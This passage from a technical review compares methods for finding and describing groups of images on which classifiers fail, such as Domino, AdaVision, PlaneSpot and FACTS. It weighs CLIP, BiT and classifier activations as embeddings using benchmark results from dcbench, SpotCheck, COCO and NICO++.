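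The method did better on planted problems. Alblas and colleagues damaged each photograph with one of five effects, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The images then formed three clusters. GPT-5 mini described them with words such as "noise-overlay" for artificial rain and snow, "vertical occlusion" for black bars, and "blur" for a mixture of motion blur and partial blackouts. It also called the last group "indoor", but a manual check did not support this.

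GPT-5 mini's descriptions of the military vehicles were much less useful. The classifier was right on only 44% of the images in one cluster, which GPT-5 mini described as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". This description lists ways images can vary, but not what these images looked like. It also omits their poor picture quality, which Alblas and colleagues considered obvious. They conclude that the method could speed up a human analyst's work but cannot yet replace it.

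The collage step weakens one of the arguments for CLIP. GPT-5 mini is given the images rather than their vectors, so it could describe clusters from DINO or from the classifier's own activations just as easily. A developer with a good generative model therefore doesn't need a shared image–text space to get a description, and can choose whichever embedding best separates the errors.

*HiBug2* (2025) names groups before searching for failures, rather than after. It uses GPT to propose attributes and their possible values, tags every image with these values, and then searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly. However, it can only find groups that the proposed attributes can describe.

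Wrong tags can also hide a failure in a rare group. *HiBug2* argues that wrong tags are unlikely to matter much, because a few misplaced images do not change a group's average performance. That is reasonable for large groups but not always for rare ones. Suppose 20 images in a set of 10,000 show a rare attribute, and the classifier is right on half of them. If GPT wrongly gives that attribute's tag to 1% of the other images, about 100 more join the group. If the classifier is right on 95% of those, its accuracy on the whole group is about 88%, which mostly hides the 50% accuracy on the images that do show the attribute.

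### Whether the descriptions are true

A description is useful for finding errors only if the classifier does badly on other images that fit the description. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested Domino's descriptions this way in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* and compared them with the results of their own tool, AdaVision.

AdaVision keeps a person involved throughout. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching pictures among the 5 billion in LAION-5B. The user marks some of the classifier's answers as right or wrong, and the tool looks for more pictures like the failures. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try.

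Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with two versions of Domino, one that generated captions with BERT and one that used OFA. Each method supplied five descriptions for each of six ImageNet categories, including bananas and brooms. For each description that made sense, the team took the first 50 matching pictures from LAION-5B and counted the classifier's failures. AdaVision's users had searched for failures of the larger classifier, ViT-H/14, and the team reused the resulting descriptions for ResNet-50.

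| Source of the description | Failures of ViT-H/14 | Failures of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These averages leave out descriptions that were nonsensical or did not mention the category, which made up 61.6% of the BERT version's descriptions and 33.3% of the OFA version's. One was "a photo of setup by banana". Another, for lemons, was "three oranges and an apple on a white background".

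Domino's sensible descriptions found five to six times as many failures of ViT-H/14 as generic descriptions did with pictures from the same source, but the improvement for ResNet-50 was much smaller. Gao and colleagues say that Domino's failure rates were close to the baselines. They were close to the classifiers' failure rates on ImageNet itself (11.5% and 23.7%), but those rates come from different pictures and a looser definition of failure.

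Domino also had fewer images to search. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 images per category, so ViT-H/14 made only about six errors in each. AdaVision's users could search billions of pictures for up to 20 minutes and check their ideas as they went. Gao and colleagues excluded the pictures that users had already seen, but the test pictures still came from the same collection. The comparison shows that a person with a search tool can find much worse failures than Domino can find in a small test set, but not how the two would compare if they used the same images.

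AdaVision's descriptions also helped repair a classifier. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images from the groups that users had found. Its accuracy on new images from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Fine-tuning on 600 generic images of the same objects raised accuracy on the groups to 82.5%, so roughly half of the gain did not depend on the descriptions.

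People seem to describe Domino's slices better than automatic captions do. In Johnson and colleagues' user study, participants looked at 20 images from each slice and wrote a description. For Domino, 73% of the descriptions were correct, a higher share than for PlaneSpot, the other slice discovery method in the study. These figures are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' results, because the object detector in this study was weaker than ViT-H/14 and the test set was much larger. Domino and PlaneSpot also use different embeddings and clustering algorithms, so CLIP may not be the reason for Domino's higher score.

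The participants often disagreed. Three people described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, they gave three different ones. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. Automatic captions have the same weakness, because a phrase that matches the average of a slice may also match many images that the classifier gets right. Domino's caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" made sense, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that fitted it.

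### Where a classifier fails and why

A correct description of a group may still not explain why the classifier fails on it. Konforti and colleagues object that most methods get their explanations from an outside language model unconnected to the classifier's reasoning. Such a model can describe what the images have in common, but the classifier may be reacting to something else, and the outside model may add biases. For example, a detector might miss cars in snow because white cars have little contrast with the background. "Cars in snow" would describe the failures correctly, but a developer who then collected pictures of red cars in snow would not solve the problem.

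CB-SLICE works on classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and then use only those concepts to predict the class. A developer can change a single concept and see whether the prediction changes, which ties the explanation directly to the decision. But the developer must build the classifier this way from the start and obtain labels for the concepts, so CB-SLICE can't explain an ordinary network that is already in use.

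*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes in words what an ordinary classifier responds to, without using any test images. The method adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier assigns strongly to a chosen class. A vision-language model then describes what the pictures have in common. If the pictures for "waterbird" all show the sea, the classifier probably uses the sea as evidence. The method starts from the classifier's responses, but the description still comes from an outside model. A developer must also work out which real images the classifier will get wrong.

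Konforti and colleagues' objection is strongest against descriptions that nobody tests. The claim that a detector does badly on cars in snow is about its results, so a developer can test it on new photographs without knowing how the detector makes its decisions. The test is the same whether the phrase came from CLIP, GPT-5 mini or a colleague.

To check each description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank images by their similarity to it, labelled up to 40 matching images by hand, and compared the detector's accuracy on them with its accuracy on typical images of the object. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the rest. Small samples make the result uncertain. If the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 40 images and 13 with 15, so a difference of 20 points could easily be due to chance in the smaller sample.

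Using CLIP to find the test images also introduces a bias. A person checking the results can remove pictures that do not fit the description, but cannot recover fitting pictures that CLIP ranked too low. Gao and colleagues note that CLIP's searches get worse as descriptions become more complex, especially when they involve relations between several things. A developer can reduce the bias by taking some test images from another source, as Gao and colleagues did with Google Images when they checked their repairs.

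To find out why the classifier fails, the developer has to change one attribute and keep the others fixed, for example by comparing white and red cars in similar snow. This is easier with sentences than with photographs, because suitable pairs of photographs are hard to collect. DrML measured how much mentioning each attribute in a sentence changed a bird classifier's output. Mentioning the ocean raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, and mentioning a bamboo forest lowered it by 0.19. These figures measure the classifier's own behaviour, but only if it is built on CLIP and only to the extent that text vectors can substitute for images.

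## How the embeddings compare on photographs

Comparing embeddings fairly requires many classifiers whose error slices are already known. Eyuboglu and colleagues built such a collection to test Domino. It contains 1,235 "settings", each with a labelled dataset, a classifier and at least one planted error slice. Of these, 984 use photographs, and the rest use chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity.

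### Planting the slices

The photographs come from CelebA, which labels every face with 40 attributes, and from ImageNet, whose categories form a hierarchy. For each setting, Eyuboglu and colleagues chose a target for the classifier to predict and another label to define the slice. They then altered the data so that a classifier trained on it would probably fail on the slice.

For a rare slice, one subcategory was made scarce, so that it supplied only 1% to 10% of a broader class. In one example from dcbench, the public release of the benchmark, the classifier has to recognise food, and the slice is hay, which the hierarchy counts as food and which makes up 1.7% of that class. For a noisy-label slice, between 1% and 30% of the images in a subcategory were given wrong labels.

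For a correlation slice, they selected CelebA faces so that the target and a second attribute had a correlation *α* between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the target is lipstick, the second attribute is earrings, and each appears in half of 10,000 selected faces. The number of faces with both must then be

10,000 × (1 + *α*)/4.

For *α* = 0.6, 4,000 faces have both lipstick and earrings, 4,000 have neither, 1,000 have only lipstick and 1,000 have only earrings. A classifier that uses earrings as evidence of lipstick will do badly on the last two groups.

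Each slice comes from an existing label, so it has an attribute that people can recognise. However, this means the benchmark leaves out attributes that nobody had labelled, and slice discovery is most useful for those.

### Trained and simulated classifiers

In the trained settings, the classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained from random weights for up to ten passes through the data. A setting counted only if accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the slice than elsewhere.

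A trained network may also fail on groups that nobody planted. If the food classifier does badly on dark photographs, and Domino returns those instead of hay, Domino has found a real error slice, but the result doesn't count as a success. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers by drawing each image's prediction at random, with probabilities that depended only on the image's label and whether it was in the slice. For photographs, the simulated classifier was right on 40% of images inside the slice and 75% outside it. Errors outside the slice had no pattern, so there was almost certainly no other error slice to find.

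| Photographic settings | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Simulated classifiers | 197 | 520 | 394 | 1,111 |

Simulated classifiers give a cleaner test of whether an embedding groups images by the planted attribute. But trained classifiers are closer to what a developer would have, and only they have activations to include in the comparison.

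### Precision-at-10

Domino learns its slices from validation images, then ranks a separate set of test images by how strongly they belong to each slice. Precision-at-10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. If Domino returns several slices, the score is the highest precision-at-10 among them.

Suppose the method returns five slices for the food classifier, the number requested in the dcbench example, and the top ten pictures in each slice include 0, 1, 7, 2 and 0 pictures of hay. The third slice gives it a score of 0.7. A developer would probably notice the hay in that slice, but would first have to look through the others because they wouldn't know which slice was the right one.

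Taking the best slice also raises the score that chance would produce. If the planted slice makes up 10% of the test images, ten random images will include one image from it on average, but the best of five random sets of ten will include about 2.2, for a score of 0.22. Low scores on this benchmark can therefore look better than they are, and the differences between embeddings are more informative than the scores.

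### Results with the algorithm held fixed

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's mixture model on four embeddings of the photographs, changing only the embedding each time. They used CLIP, the image-only BiT, the classifier's own activations, and the last layer of a ResNet-50 with random weights.

| Embedding | Simulated classifiers | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.570 | no difference from BiT |
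| BiT | about 0.48 | no difference from CLIP |
| Classifier's activations | not applicable | nearly 0.15 below CLIP and BiT |
| Untrained network | about 0.34 | not stated |

With simulated classifiers, CLIP's lead over BiT is too large to be due to chance in the choice of settings. The 95% confidence interval for CLIP's score is 0.554 to 0.586, though the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because many settings share the same faces and attributes and so are not independent. If Eyuboglu and colleagues calculated the interval in the usual way, the standard deviation between settings is about 0.27. With that much variation, a developer with one classifier could easily find that BiT does better, even though CLIP is better on average.

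The untrained network's score shows how well Domino works without a good embedding. Domino still uses the labels and predictions, and even random layers preserve some information about colour and texture. BiT, which was trained without captions, scored about 14 points higher than the untrained network, and CLIP scored 23 points higher, so BiT achieved roughly three-fifths of CLIP's improvement.

With trained classifiers, CLIP no longer did better than BiT, but both did much better than the classifier's activations. The second result matters more to developers, since GEORGE and Spotlight were both designed to use activations. But these classifiers were trained from random weights on only one narrow task. Many developers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose activations may retain more attributes unrelated to the task, so the gap between embeddings and activations could be smaller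 for them.

Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work gives a more favourable impression of CLIP. It reports that image–text embeddings beat other embeddings by at least 9 points and the classifier's activations by 15. However, the 9 points come from simulated classifiers and the 15 from trained ones. With trained classifiers, CLIP did no better than BiT.

### Correlation slices need less help from an embedding

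The gap between CLIP and the activations was much smaller on correlation slices, as expected if a classifier encodes the attribute that causes its errors.

These slices make up 53% of the trained photographic settings, so they strongly affect the average. If CLIP led by 5 points on them, for example, it would have to lead by about 26 on the others for the overall gap to be 15. The average therefore understates how much a developer might gain from an outside embedding when looking for rare or noisy-label slices.

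The confusion matrix alone beat Domino's mixture model on such slices, and the lipstick example shows how well it can do. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts lipstick for 40% of the 1,000 faces with earrings but no lipstick, and 5% of the 4,000 faces with neither. That gives 400 false positives with earrings and 200 without. Ten false positives chosen at random would include six or seven members of the slice on average, for an expected score of 0.67, although the slice is only 10% of the data.

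Dividing the false positives further can lower this score if the embedding represents pose or hair colour more strongly than earrings. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. This is easy to try, though the developer still has to notice the earrings among the other features the faces share.

### Why CLIP's lead over BiT might disappear

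Eyuboglu and colleagues expected lower scores with trained classifiers than with simulated ones, because trained classifiers have other error slices that the algorithm may find instead of the planted ones, and they usually make fewer errors on the planted ones. If a test set contains 100 images from a slice, a simulated classifier gets about 60 of them wrong, but a trained one with 80% accuracy on that slice gets only 20 wrong. The algorithm then has a third as many errors from which to locate the slice.

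Some planted slices may not have been error slices. Yu and colleagues examined the 886 trained photographic settings they found in the public release, and the classifier did better on some of the slices than it did overall. The original experiments required a ten-point drop, so they should have excluded these slices. It is unclear whether the exclusion failed or the release differs from what Eyuboglu and colleagues tested. If the original averages included such slices, every embedding would have scored lower for failing to find errors that did not exist.

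Eyuboglu and colleagues found that rare slices were the hardest to discover, whichever embedding they used. But when Yu and colleagues reran Domino with CLIP, it did better on rare slices than on correlation slices. They used only the worst slice in each setting and had fewer rare settings (118 instead of 177), which may explain the reversal. Conclusions about particular kinds of slice seem to depend on such details of the evaluation.

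This noise should shrink the differences between embeddings, but it probably doesn't fully explain the tie. On the same trained classifiers, the outside embeddings and the activations still differed by nearly 15 points. A test that can detect that gap should also have detected some of a 9-point lead for CLIP, unless the noise affected that comparison much more.

Real errors may also depend more on an image's appearance than simulated ones do, which would explain why the results favour CLIP for simulated classifiers but not for trained ones. A simulated classifier is equally likely to miss any picture of hay. A trained one might recognise golden bales in a field but miss loose hay in a dark barn, so its errors would share colours and textures as well as a subject. BiT might group such images as well as CLIP does, even if CLIP is better at recognising hay in general. Nobody appears to have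 tested this explanation.

### Which BiT, and what it had already learned

BiT is a family of networks, and the Domino paper doesn't specify which one it used. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) describes three training sets. BiT-S was trained on the part of ImageNet that most researchers use, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. BiT-M was trained on the full ImageNet collection of 14.2 million images in about 21,000 categories, and BiT-L on about 300 million images with noisy labels.

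The Domino software that Eyuboglu and colleagues released offers only versions of BiT-M and uses the smallest by default, so BiT-M is the most likely candidate, although the paper may have used different code.

If they did use BiT-M, it had probably already been trained to recognize the categories planted as slices in many of the ImageNet settings. Its 21,000 categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and the planted ImageNet slices are WordNet categories too. A network trained to tell hay from thousands of other things should have little trouble grouping pictures of hay. BiT-M had probably also been trained on many of the same photographs, since the 1,000-category ImageNet set is drawn from the full collection.

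This overlap gives BiT an advantage on rare and noisy-label slices, which come from ImageNet. It could have hidden a benefit of training on captions, because BiT might do worse on slices that don't match a category it has learned. CLIP probably had a similar advantage, since its 500,000 search queries must have covered many everyday objects. The overlap matters less for CelebA, where the slices depend on combinations of attributes.

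Comparing CLIP with BiT-M also blurs the distinction between training with and without text. BiT-M is not trained on captions, but people chose its 21,000 category names for much the same reason that they mention things in captions, which is to describe differences they care about. A tie between CLIP and BiT-M would not show that a network trained without any labels, such as DINO, would do equally well.

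Lower image resolution may also have put BiT at a disadvantage. By default, the Domino software shrinks each photograph to 128 × 128 pixels before passing it to BiT. When Kolesnikov and colleagues adapted BiT to new tasks, they used crops of that size only for very small images, and crops of at least 384 × 384 for larger ones. Domino's default CLIP model, ViT-B/32, takes images of 224 × 224, which have about three times as many pixels as BiT's. If the paper used these defaults, part of CLIP's 9-point lead could come from the higher resolution.

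The two networks also differ in design and in the amount of training data (400 million images for CLIP and 14.2 million for BiT-M), so neither the lead with simulated classifiers nor the tie with trained ones isolates the effect of captions.

### The 36% figure

Domino identified 36% of the benchmark's 1,235 planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A planted slice counts as identified if the precision of a discovered slice exceeds a chosen threshold, so the 36% figure depends on that threshold.

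These 12 points come from comparing complete methods, so they don't measure CLIP's contribution alone. Domino combines image–text embeddings with a new mixture model, while the earlier methods use other algorithms and usually other embeddings. The mixture model probably contributed a lot, since with the same embeddings it scored roughly twice as high as the next best algorithm on rare and noisy-label photographs. With trained classifiers, replacing BiT with CLIP made no difference.

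The figure also includes X-rays and brain recordings, which need different embeddings. Even with both improvements, Domino missed 64% of the slices its developers had planted, all defined by labels people already use.

### The age classifier with other embeddings

Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison with failure directions. They repeated their test on the age classifier, replacing CLIP with Inception, an image-only network trained on ImageNet.

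Inception was only slightly worse than CLIP at picking out the old women and young men. ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories don't include "man" or "woman", so Inception had not learned the planted attribute by name, whereas BiT may have learned hay that way. Recognising things that differ between men and women in celebrity photographs, such as neckties and lipstick, may have been enough. But this is one planted correlation in one dataset, and gender strongly affects how a face looks. The gap in performance between the two embeddings might have been larger with a subtler attribute.

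With the classifier's own activations, the SVM mostly reproduced the classifier's confidence, which is nearly inevitable. The classifier predicts "old" when

*v*·*x* + *c* > 0,

where *x* is the image's activation vector, *v* is the difference between the weights for the two classes and *c* is a constant. Among faces whose true label is "old", the correct predictions are exactly those on the positive side of this boundary, and the errors are exactly those on the other side. An SVM that tries to separate them with a flat boundary can therefore simply recover the classifier's own. Ranking images by their distance from that boundary is the same as ranking them by confidence.

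High cross-validated accuracy would therefore mean very little here. The activations also didn't help choose which training images to give more weight in retraining. The classifier had made almost no errors on these images, so the SVM marked all of them as correct, including those of old women.

This is strong evidence against using activations with failure directions, but weaker evidence that activations lack information about gender. A method that clusters activations, as GEORGE does, might still separate old women from old men, because it does not start by fitting a boundary between right and wrong predictions.

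Domino may have a milder version of the same problem. Its mixture model already uses the classifier's prediction, and the classifier's activations partly repeat that information. An embedding from another model is more likely to add new information, which could explain some of the 15-point gap.

### Newer encoders

CLIP and BiT are now old, and stronger networks of both kinds are available, such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the same slice discovery algorithm on these two newer networks and measured how well each recovers known error slices in photographs. The closest recent studies each leave out the newer encoders, the known slices or the classifier's errors.

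Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison. They ran their neighbour-linking method on a CelebA hair-colour classifier using three embeddings, two from versions of CLIP and one from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. One CLIP version also uses a ResNet-50, so it differs from the ImageNet embedding mainly in how the network was trained. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the slice found with each embedding. Lower accuracy means a harder slice.

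| Embedding | Blond faces | Other faces |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 33.8% | 75.7% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 29.3% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet labels (ResNet-50) | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Whole class | 76.4% | 98.2% |

All three embeddings found groups on which the classifier did far worse than usual, and neither kind of training was consistently better. The differences are also small given how few images each slice contains. If the test set has about as many blond faces as the validation set, each slice of blond faces contains about 150 images, and the accuracy on each has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

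The table doesn't show whether the slices were equally easy to recognise. Yu and colleagues show coherent examples from the two ResNet-50 embeddings, but do not count how many of the images show blond men, the group known to be difficult. They also report a compactness score, on which both CLIP versions did better. This score counts links between neighbouring images in an embedding, so it is a questionable way to compare embeddings.

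Two other recent studies can't show which embedding is better because they replaced the algorithm along with the embedding. Wang and colleagues used vectors that reflect how training images influenced each prediction, and did better than Domino in 1,219 of the 1,235 settings. Konforti and colleagues compared Domino with clustering a classifier's scores for named concepts.

Alblas and colleagues used a newer image–text encoder, PE-Core. In their search for the best settings, they tried several ways of reducing and clustering the vectors, but no other encoder. For the military vehicles, PE-Core was also the classifier under study. It assigned each image to a class without further training, and its vectors were then used to group its own mistakes. An image that PE-Core misclassified might therefore also have had a misleading vector, which may have contributed to the poor cluster descriptions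 for those vehicles. An image–text embedding is thus not always independent of the classifier being examined. As more developers build classifiers on CLIP-like encoders, they will have to choose a different network to examine the errors.

Direct comparisons of newer embeddings don't involve classifier errors. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) presents a method for finding groups of images that one embedding separates and another does not. DINOv2 separated some groups that CLIP mixed together. When words were printed over ImageNet photographs, CLIP tended to group the images by the words instead of the objects. This fits the differences Liu and colleagues found between CLIP and DINO.

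The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because dcbench includes the trained classifiers, their predictions and the slice labels, along with CLIP vectors and activations for each setting. A researcher would only have to compute SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 vectors for the photographs and run an existing algorithm on them.

### Independence and language

The evidence for using an embedding from outside the classifier is good, at least for rare and noisy-label slices. CLIP and BiT both beat the classifier's own activations by a wide margin across hundreds of trained classifiers, and CLIP and Inception did so on the age task. However, these networks were also trained on far more varied images than the classifiers were, so their advantage could come from that training as much as from being independent of the classifier.

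One could separate the two explanations by training a second ResNet-18 on the same task from different random weights, then using its activations to examine the first. The second network would have the same narrow training but would not share the first one's exact decision boundary or memorised images. If its activations worked nearly as well as BiT's, then BiT's main benefit would be its independence from the first network. Neither Eyuboglu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues included such a network.

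The evidence that training on language helps an embedding find errors in photographs is weaker. CLIP's clearest win was on simulated errors, and BiT may have received smaller images in that comparison. On real errors, BiT matched CLIP across 984 settings, Inception came close on the age task, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 led to slices about as hard as CLIP's. All three image-only networks were trained on category labels chosen by people, so these results don't show that an embedding can work without any human concepts. They do suggest that a developer with a good image-only network has little reason to expect CLIP to find many more error slices in ordinary photographs.

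## When the classifier's own representation does as well or better

In tests on photographs, Domino's algorithm found planted slices more reliably with CLIP or BiT than with the classifier's own activations. Plumb and colleagues got the opposite result on simple computer-drawn scenes, where the algorithm found 64% of the error slices with CLIP and 80% with the activations.

### Scenes in which every failure is known

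Their benchmark, SpotCheck, consists of generated pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text on a grey or speckled background. Objects vary in size, colour and texture, and the classifier (a ResNet-18) predicts whether a picture contains a square. To create an error slice, Plumb and colleagues choose a combination of five to seven features, such as a striped orange square with text on a speckled background, and give every training picture with that combination the wrong label, while keeping the test labels correct. They made 100 datasets with one to three slices each and trained a classifier on each dataset.

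These classifiers were right on about 99% of pictures outside the planted slices and almost none inside them, so few errors remain that could form another slice. A discovered group that matches no planted slice is therefore a false alarm, unlike in dcbench.

A discovered group belongs to a true slice if at least 80% of its images come from that slice. A method finds a slice if the groups that belong to that slice contain at least 80% of its images between them. The discovery rate is the share of true slices that the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no slice. These measures are a harder test than precision-at-10, which counts only the first ten images.

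| Method | Embedding | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Outside image network | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Spotlight | Classifier's activations | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | Classifier's activations | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's activations | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The two Domino rows differ only in the embedding. The discovery rates have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap.

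PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, uses a different algorithm from the one in the second Domino row. It reduces the activations for one class to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits an ordinary Gaussian mixture. It then ranks the resulting groups by error rate times number of errors.

Such choices can matter more than the embedding. On 20 datasets set aside for tuning, adding the confidence coordinate raised PlaneSpot's discovery rate from 0.57 to 0.95. On another 50, the rate was 0.85 with a two-dimensional layout and 0.53 with a sixteen-dimensional one. Neither change altered the activations. Plumb and colleagues also looked at ten datasets in which PlaneSpot had merged several slices into one group. In eight of them, a person could easily see the slices as separate clusters in the two-dimensional layout, so the clustering step had caused the merging.

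Using embeddings from outside networks also made Barlow and Domino (with CLIP) more sensitive than PlaneSpot and Spotlight to which features defined a slice. All four methods had trouble when a slice's definition included whether the square was above the middle of the picture.

### The same methods on photographs

Plumb and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect animals, vehicles or furniture in COCO photographs, again mislabelling whole groups, such as zebras, or elephants pictured with people. In 65 of 90 attempts, the classifier learned every intended failure. In a smaller test on another collection, OpenImages, the classifiers had to tell birds from other animals, and the slices were kinds of bird, such as chickens.

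| Discovery rate | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot (activations) | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino (CLIP) | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight (activations) | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Barlow (outside image network) | 0.09 | 0.39 |

These scores are lower than the SpotCheck ones even though the thresholds were more lenient. On COCO, both thresholds were 50%, and on OpenImages a method had to cover only 30% of a slice. With standard errors of about 0.05, the top three methods are indistinguishable on OpenImages, and PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is weak evidence at best that it is the better method. Domino did better when a COCO classifier failed on one broad group, and PlaneSpot did better when the classifier failed on several.

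Spotlight beat Domino on the drawn scenes but did much worse on COCO. Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP suits photographs better because it was trained on images from the web, which are more like COCO than like coloured squares. This is a hypothesis, because they swapped Domino's embedding only on the drawn scenes. Domino and Spotlight also use different algorithms, so the embedding may not explain the whole gap on COCO. PlaneSpot's score suggests that the activations did contain the information needed to find many of the slices that Spotlight missed. Spotlight is also sensitive to the minimum size set for a spotlight. On the drawn scenes, doubling this setting from 0.02 to 0.04 cut its discovery rate from 0.88 to 0.48, and a value that worked there may have been wrong for COCO.

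PlaneSpot's algorithm does not always perform better either. When Yu and colleagues tested it on the trained photographic classifiers from dcbench, its precision-at-10 was the lowest of the four methods they compared, at 26% on correlation slices, 18% on rare slices and 29% on noisy-label slices. They appear to have given every method CLIP vectors. If so, the low scores are evidence against the algorithm, but not for or against using activations.

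When Eyuboglu and colleagues swapped the embedding on photographs, CLIP beat the classifier's activations by nearly 15 points, which supports the hypothesis. But their classifiers also failed for different reasons from those in SpotCheck, and this could explain the reversal just as well.

### Failures that a classifier has learned

A SpotCheck classifier is right about almost every picture with a square, except those with the chosen combination of features, which it almost always gets wrong. To do this it must detect the combination, so its activations must separate those pictures from the others. Through training on wrong labels, it has learned to recognise the attribute that slice discovery is meant to find, whatever that attribute is. CLIP has had no such training, so its success depends on how well it happens to represent stripes or speckles. This would explain why results from the outside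 networks varied more with the features that defined a slice.

When a classifier fails on a group because it has seen too few examples, it need not have learned to encode what the group has in common. Plumb and colleagues tried to produce such failures by leaving a group out of training. The classifier did not do significantly worse on that group in any of 50 datasets, presumably because it only had to recognise a square, which is easy in any surroundings. SpotCheck therefore tests only failures that the classifier has learned.

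They also tried mislabelling only part of each group. When they flipped half the labels at random, the classifier learned all the intended failures in 36 of 50 datasets. When they flipped 30%, it did so in only 5. This makes sense because when 30% of a group's labels are wrong, the correct label is still the best guess for every image in the group.

Such a classifier can still gain a little by recognising the group and lowering its confidence. Suppose it is normally 99% confident in the correct answer. If all of a group's labels are wrong, learning to reverse its answer reduces its average loss on the group by about 4.6 (−log 0.01). If 30% are wrong, lowering its confidence to 70% reduces the loss by about 0.8, which is the most it can gain and about a sixth of what it gains from telling the group apart when all the labels are wrong.

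In Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments, the noisy-label slices had at most 30% wrong labels and the rare slices had correct labels, so representing the group would have helped those classifiers fit their training labels much less than it helped SpotCheck's. The correlation slices in the same experiments are closer to SpotCheck, because the classifier relies on the misleading attribute, and CLIP's lead over the activations was much smaller on these slices. The cause of a failure may therefore matter more than whether the images are photographs. One could test this by running Domino on the activations of the COCO classifiers, which were trained on photographs with whole groups mislabelled. If the activations beat CLIP there too, the cause of the failure would have to be what explains the difference.

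### Which sort of failure is natural

Nobody appears to have counted how many natural failures are of each kind, and Plumb and colleagues call it an open question whether planted failures resemble natural ones. The classifier clearly learned the chest-drain failure, and k-means found it easily in the activations. K-means barely separated degenerative joint disease in the limb X-rays, where most of the labels were correct and treating the disease as a separate group would have helped the classifier less.

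Plumb and colleagues also examined nine failures that earlier researchers had reported in ordinarily trained classifiers, such as poor recognition of neckties when nobody is wearing them. They plotted the activations for each class in two dimensions and could see eight of the nine, including the blond men in CelebA that GEORGE had failed to isolate. The exception was tiger cats whose faces were not shown close up.

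In one case the activations suggested a better description. Earlier work had reported that a classifier relied on people's hands to recognise tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with. The layout of the activations suggested that underwater images were the difficult ones. On 40 new photographs of each kind, the classifier recognised all the tench held by people, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. The difference is only a few images, but it is consistent with underwater images being harder.

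Activations of natural classifiers seem to keep more information than clustering algorithms usually recover from them. Several of the groups formed small or oddly shaped clusters, or looked like scattered outliers, which a standard algorithm would probably miss. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the layouts showed training images. Most of the nine failures also involved context, such as people or dining tables, that the classifier had probably learned to use, so the exercise is weaker evidence about failures caused by a lack of examples.

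### Making the misleading attribute stronger

FACTS, the method of Yenamandra and colleagues, makes a misleading attribute easier to find by training a classifier to rely on it more. It has three steps:

1. Train new classifiers on the same data with various penalties on large weights. A heavy penalty leaves a network able to learn only simple rules, such as "grass means bird".
2. Keep the classifier for which the probability of the correct class varies most among images of the same class. Images that fit the misleading rule should have high probabilities, and exceptions low ones.
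3. For each class, fit a mixture model to two sets of numbers: the images' CLIP vectors and the new classifier's logits, which are its raw scores for the classes.

The mixture in FACTS has the same form as Domino's, with the logits in place of the labels and predictions. FACTS therefore clusters on both CLIP embeddings and logits, and the logits apparently matter more. *HiBug2* mentions only the clustering in CLIP's space.

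The hardest test used photographs of six broad classes in six settings from the NICO++ dataset. About 95% of the images from each setting showed one class, such as birds on grass or boats on water. The other five settings were unusual for that class, and each of these 30 class–setting pairs was a slice.

| Information given to the algorithm | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Domino, with CLIP | 0.27 |
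| FACTS, with CLIP only | 0.38 |
| FACTS, with CLIP and an ordinary classifier's logits | 0.36 |
| FACTS, with the new classifier's logits only | 0.58 |
| FACTS, with CLIP and the new classifier's logits | 0.62 |

The first two rows use the same embedding, so the 11-point difference between them comes from the algorithm. Adding the new classifier's logits brought another 24 points, which came from the representation. Using CLIP with the logits scored only 4 points higher than using the logits alone.

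The ordinary classifier's logits did not help, because that classifier had practically memorised the exceptions. Its training accuracy was only 0.1 points lower on unusual images than on usual ones, compared with 23 points lower for the classifier with the heavy penalty. The useful representation therefore came from a second network that Yenamandra and colleagues had deliberately made worse, rather than from the classifier under study.

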